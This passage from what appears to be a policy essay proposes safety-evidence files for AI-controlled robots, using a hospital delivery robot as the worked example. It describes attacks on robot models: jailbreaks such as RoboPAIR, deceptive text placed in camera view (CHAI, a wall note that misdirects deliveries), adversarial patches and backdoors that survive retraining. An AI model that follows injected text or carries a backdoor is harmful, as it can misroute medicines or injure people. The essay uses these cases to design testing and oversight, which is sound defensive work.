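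Google DeepMind states that it carried out safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, on specific robots. It tracked collision rates and quality of movement, but the 2026 card omits the results and gives no other safety figures. The card also omits the points where an attacker could get in, what the red team knew and how many attacks it tried. Google at least named new kinds of jailbreak as a risk in the card for the previous version, *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), but the 2026 card doesn't mention them.

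The newer card includes one disclosure that is close to what Ando wants and that a maker of delivery robots would need. The company places the risks of mobile robots outside the card's scope because it evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots.

Some of the information missing from the model card belongs in other documents. A model developer can't describe the brakes of a robot it has never seen, and Google DeepMind has a separate safety technical report for this family of models. But a robot maker with only the card couldn't tell whether the collision rate was 1% or 20%.

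Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the card for a related model that plans tasks and passes them to a VLA, is more direct. It prohibits using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A hospital considering a robot with this planner would want to see that restriction on the first page.

A claim can easily reach readers without the restrictions that qualify it. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner successfully halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby. But in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind cautions that its models' ability to detect people and stop is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Both statements can be true, but a factory operator who read only the first might remove the laser scanner.

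*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *ARC* (2026), another governance proposal, objects that this benchmark doesn't certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The objection is sound, even though *ARC* offers its own scheme to fill that gap. For example, a planner can pass every question about lifts without anyone having checked the lifts in the hospital where the robot will work.

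### The contents of the file

The middle column of the table below lists what regulators already require or recommend and what researchers have proposed. The right-hand column adds inferences from the cases.

| Item | Existing rule, practice or proposal | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and operating limits | EU machinery instructions; certification for stated domains | State who can get close to the robot |
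| Surface inventory | FDA architecture views; published lists of attack surfaces | Complete every row, and list each outside supplier of a model or cloud service |
| Graded claims | FDA test reports; the regulator's attacker for nuclear plants | Count attempts and physical outcomes against an adaptive attacker |
| Untested areas | "Not measured" entries in research papers | Attach a restriction that lasts until somebody runs the test |
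| Safeguards independent of the model | Safety functions in EU machinery law; developers' advice to use layers | Test them with the most dangerous commands the model could issue |
| Remaining risk | Warnings in EU machinery instructions | Put successful attacks and their rates on the first page |
| Access levels | Nuclear and aircraft practice | Show buyers every result but not the working attack |
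| Incident reports | Deadlines in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Include near misses and researchers' demonstrations |
| Events that force retesting | New FDA submissions for some changes; certificates that expire | Include retraining and published attacks on shared parts |

The operating limits need to include more than a map. Ando's term "site envelope" covers the space, the workflow, the network and what the model can interpret. The delivery robot could be in the right place but outside its envelope because the lifts are overloaded or the ward has changed its routine. The limits should also cover access by strangers, since a pharmacy counter behind a locked door needs different tests from one that opens onto a waiting room.

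The twelve surfaces that Liu, Guo and colleagues distinguish would work well as the rows of the inventory. If a surface didn't apply, the maker would explain why. Each surface needs its own row because a defence against one kind of attack can be useless against another. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes RoboPAIR, an attack that uses harmful instructions and often succeeds on every attempt, and CHAI, which places deceptive text where a robot's cameras will see it. A filter on typed commands wouldn't protect a robot against CHAI.

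Claims about attacks should cover injuries as well as failed tasks, and *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) criticises attack studies for leaving physical safety out. The file needs both kinds of figure because a completion rate alone doesn't show whether any of the failures were crashes. In a driving experiment described in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, GPT-4, now an old model, completed 72.4% of 500 simulated scenarios with a collision rate of 4.1%, while human drivers completed 98.0% without a collision.

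The regulator would set the minimum capability of the attacker that a maker must test against. For robots in public areas, the minimum might be two people with ten days, access to the public base model and full knowledge of the defences.

Ando writes that an unmeasured quality is not the same as a failed one. That is reasonable for a research paper, whose readers can wait for more evidence, but a hospital has to decide whether to switch the robot on. If an "untested" entry had no consequences, it would also be the easiest entry for a maker to write.

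Safeguards outside the model deserve the most rigorous tests. *LEASH* (2026) presents a safety layer that developers can add to nearly any robot run by a large AI model. Such layers are convenient, but a layer that uses the same camera image as the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model isn't independent of that model.

To check independence, testers can replace the VLA with a program that issues the most dangerous commands the robot's controller will accept. If the delivery robot still stops within its force limit when it touches a dummy, the result applies to adversarial patches, jailbreaks and backdoors, including future ones, as long as they act only through the model. This is probably the most valuable test in the file. It doesn't cover wrong deliveries or stolen recordings, which a brake can't prevent, or an attacker who takes over the brake's controller.

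The maker should state the risk that remains if somebody does attack. At the wall note's 15% success rate, robots that pass such a note 25 times a day would make about four wrong deliveries a day until someone removes the note. The hospital would therefore need to measure how quickly staff notice, because the maker can't measure that in its laboratory.

Access would have three levels. The public would get the summary, including known weaknesses and the number of failed tests. Buyers would also get the inventory, the results for each claim and the restrictions. Only the regulator and the people who test or repair the robot would get working attacks, for the reasons that apply to aircraft and nuclear plants.

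The duty to report incidents has to be wider than the EU's, which covers exploited flaws and severe incidents, because a researcher can demonstrate a danger before anyone gets hurt. Makers also need to know how long to keep their records. The Machinery Regulation requires them to keep records of safety decisions for a year, and the AI Act requires them to keep logs for at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call these requirements contradictory, but a maker that keeps both the records and the logs for a year satisfies both laws.

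Retesting everything after every change would be wasteful, so each event should reopen only the claims it could affect.

| Event | What the maker repeats |
|---|---|
| New model weights | Attacks on the model |
| New or repositioned camera | Attacks on perception |
| New robot body | Nearly everything, including braking and contact force |
| New site | A short check of lighting, lifts, network and public access |
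| Change to the cloud service | Tests of accounts, keys and delays |
| Published attack on a shared part | That attack, adapted to this robot |

Makers will probably resist the rule about new bodies more than any other. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Safety tests would take far longer. Kim and colleagues list revalidation for a new body as a topic for future research, so makers have no accepted way to shorten these tests yet.

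### The delivery robot's package

The delivery robot's maker could now assemble a package. The details and results below are invented and continue those in the four-row ledger.

- The summary is two pages long and begins with the 15 wrong-room deliveries in 100 runs.
- The operating limits cover eight wards on two floors, a maximum of walking speed, software version 4.2 and a dated release of the cloud service.
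- The surface inventory names the supplier of the base VLA, the contractor that retrained it and the company that hosts the cloud service.
- The test reports include the failures and describe what the testers knew.
- In the hostile-command test, the robot touched a dummy 300 times at full speed and load, and never exceeded the force limit.
- A page on missing information records that the base model's supplier did not disclose its training data or its red-team results.
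- The update plan gives a contact for reporting flaws and lists the events that force a retest.

If no regulator covers the robot, the hospital hires an assessor to review the package. The assessor decides on each function separately, because a robot may be fit to drive down a corridor but not to use its arm.

| Function | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in ward corridors | Approve | The brake worked under hostile commands, and no patch diverted the robot |
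| Carrying medicines | Restrict to a locked drawer | The wall note still works, but a nurse at the right bed has to open the drawer |
| Using the arm at the pharmacy counter | Restrict; staff load the robot by hand | Nobody has tried the published patch attacks on this arm |
| Travelling by lift | Refuse for now | Nobody has tested the lift messages, and a stranded robot could block a lift that an emergency team needs |

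The first decision needs more support than the 300 contacts, which show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The assessor would also want failure data for the brake's parts and a calculation of the stopping distance. If the brake had failed the hostile-command test, the assessor should have refused the whole robot, whatever its other results. The assessor should also refuse it if the maker withheld a failed trial, because every other result in the package depends on the maker's honesty.

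Suppose the arm later passes a counter trial and the hospital starts using it. Six months afterwards, a university publishes a printed patch that makes arms running on the same public VLA swing sideways. The entry for the counter immediately changes to "published elsewhere and untested". The maker has one working day to tell its customers, and staff go back to loading the robot by hand while the corridor deliveries continue.

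The maker then adapts the patch to its own cameras and runs 60 trials with the normal safeguards on. If the arm never swings, the rate for that patch is below about 5%, and the hospital can use the arm again. If it swings in nine trials, the true rate is roughly 7% to 27%, and the arm stays off wherever the public can reach the counter. If the university used a better search method, the maker should also use it to repeat its earlier search for corridor patches, because it might find patches the first search missed.

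The first published evidence may be very limited. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an experiment by Sun and Zhang in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical arm and caused a harmful outcome in all five tasks they tried, with one trial each. Five trials are too few to establish a rate and don't show what a different robot would do, but they are enough to reopen the relevant entry for any robot built on that model.

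Somebody also has to notice when an attack is published. Hundreds of makers could each read every new paper, but it would take less work for a public body to keep a list of published attacks by base model and alert every maker that has declared the affected model in its inventory.

### Paperwork and safety

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and in the Nimrod Review of 2009 the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on it would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe, and treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems, which prepared most of the safety case, presented the task as finished although many hazards remained open.

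A robot maker could fill in its file the same way. Haddon-Cave recommended, among other things, shorter documents that focus on the real risks and that the people who operate the equipment can understand. The two-page summary and the hostile-command test follow that advice, and the assessor can also choose a claim and ask to see the test repeated. A company that believes its robot is safe can still easily write a plausible threat model without looking hard for threats, and no format can prevent that. Ando's comparison of scores with later failures would at least show whether the paperwork was useful.

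### Tests chosen to be passed

A maker that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones. The regulator can limit this by defining the attacker that makers must test against, keeping some test patterns secret and having outsiders repeat a sample of the trials. It should also require makers to file their test plans before the first run, so that any missing results would be obvious.

These measures answer most of the objection for known attacks. They are weaker against new ones, because makers will train their models to pass whatever test the regulator uses. They also depend on the regulator resisting pressure to make the tests easier, and the changes to the NRC's exercises in 2026 show that it may not.

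### Costs and assessors

Most machinery makers are small, and testing takes about the same amount of work however many robots a company sells. The 960 runs for the ledger and the hostile-command test would take about 20 working days at ten minutes each, and the ten-day search by two people would add another 20 days of work. The total of about 40 days works out to one day per robot if the maker sells 40, and about five minutes per robot if it sells 4,000.

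Shared tools would reduce the cost. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a library of reusable parts for testing AI models that control robots. Its two small benchmarks, one with four manipulation tasks and one with four unsafe instructions, each took under two days to set up and run with an initial model. Suppliers could also test a base model once for all their customers, and low-risk robots could have a shorter file. Writing "not measured" takes almost no effort, though the restriction that comes with it may reduce sales. Trials with the finished robot can't be shared this way. Some small firms would therefore have to sell robots for narrower uses or leave the market, and a government wanting to avoid this would have to pay for some of the testing.

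The shortage of assessors is harder to fix. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate embodied AI. If a country had 200 such products, and each needed a 15-day first review and four three-day update reviews a year, the first year's work would occupy about 25 full-time assessors. Nearly half of their time would go to updates. Governments could train that many people, but probably not within a year, and AI companies would compete to hire them.

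The strongest practical objection to introducing the whole regime at once is that many buyers would have an evidence package but nobody qualified to judge it. The regime could instead start with robots that work near the public and are strong or fast enough to injure someone, then add others as the capacity to review packages grows.

### Suppliers that withhold information

A robot maker often builds on a model from a much larger company, which may refuse to disclose its training data or test results. The maker can make up for some of the missing evidence by testing the finished robot, and the hostile-command test requires no information about the model. The supplier could protect its trade secrets by sending its evidence straight to the regulator. If it refused even that, the assessor could restrict the robot's use, which would give the maker a commercial reason to choose a more open supplier.

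None of this works well against a backdoor. *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article in The Robot Report, notes that the backdoor in *BadVLA* remained effective after further training. VicOne, which paid for the article, sells security tests for robots and so has an interest in the warning. Still, given the finding, a robot maker can't assume that training on hospital data will remove a backdoor from the base model. The maker would still need the supplier's training records and evidence of who could change the weights. If the supplier won't show those to anyone, the objection stands, and the assessor should approve only those functions in which the robot's other safeguards would prevent serious harm even if an attacker controlled the model.
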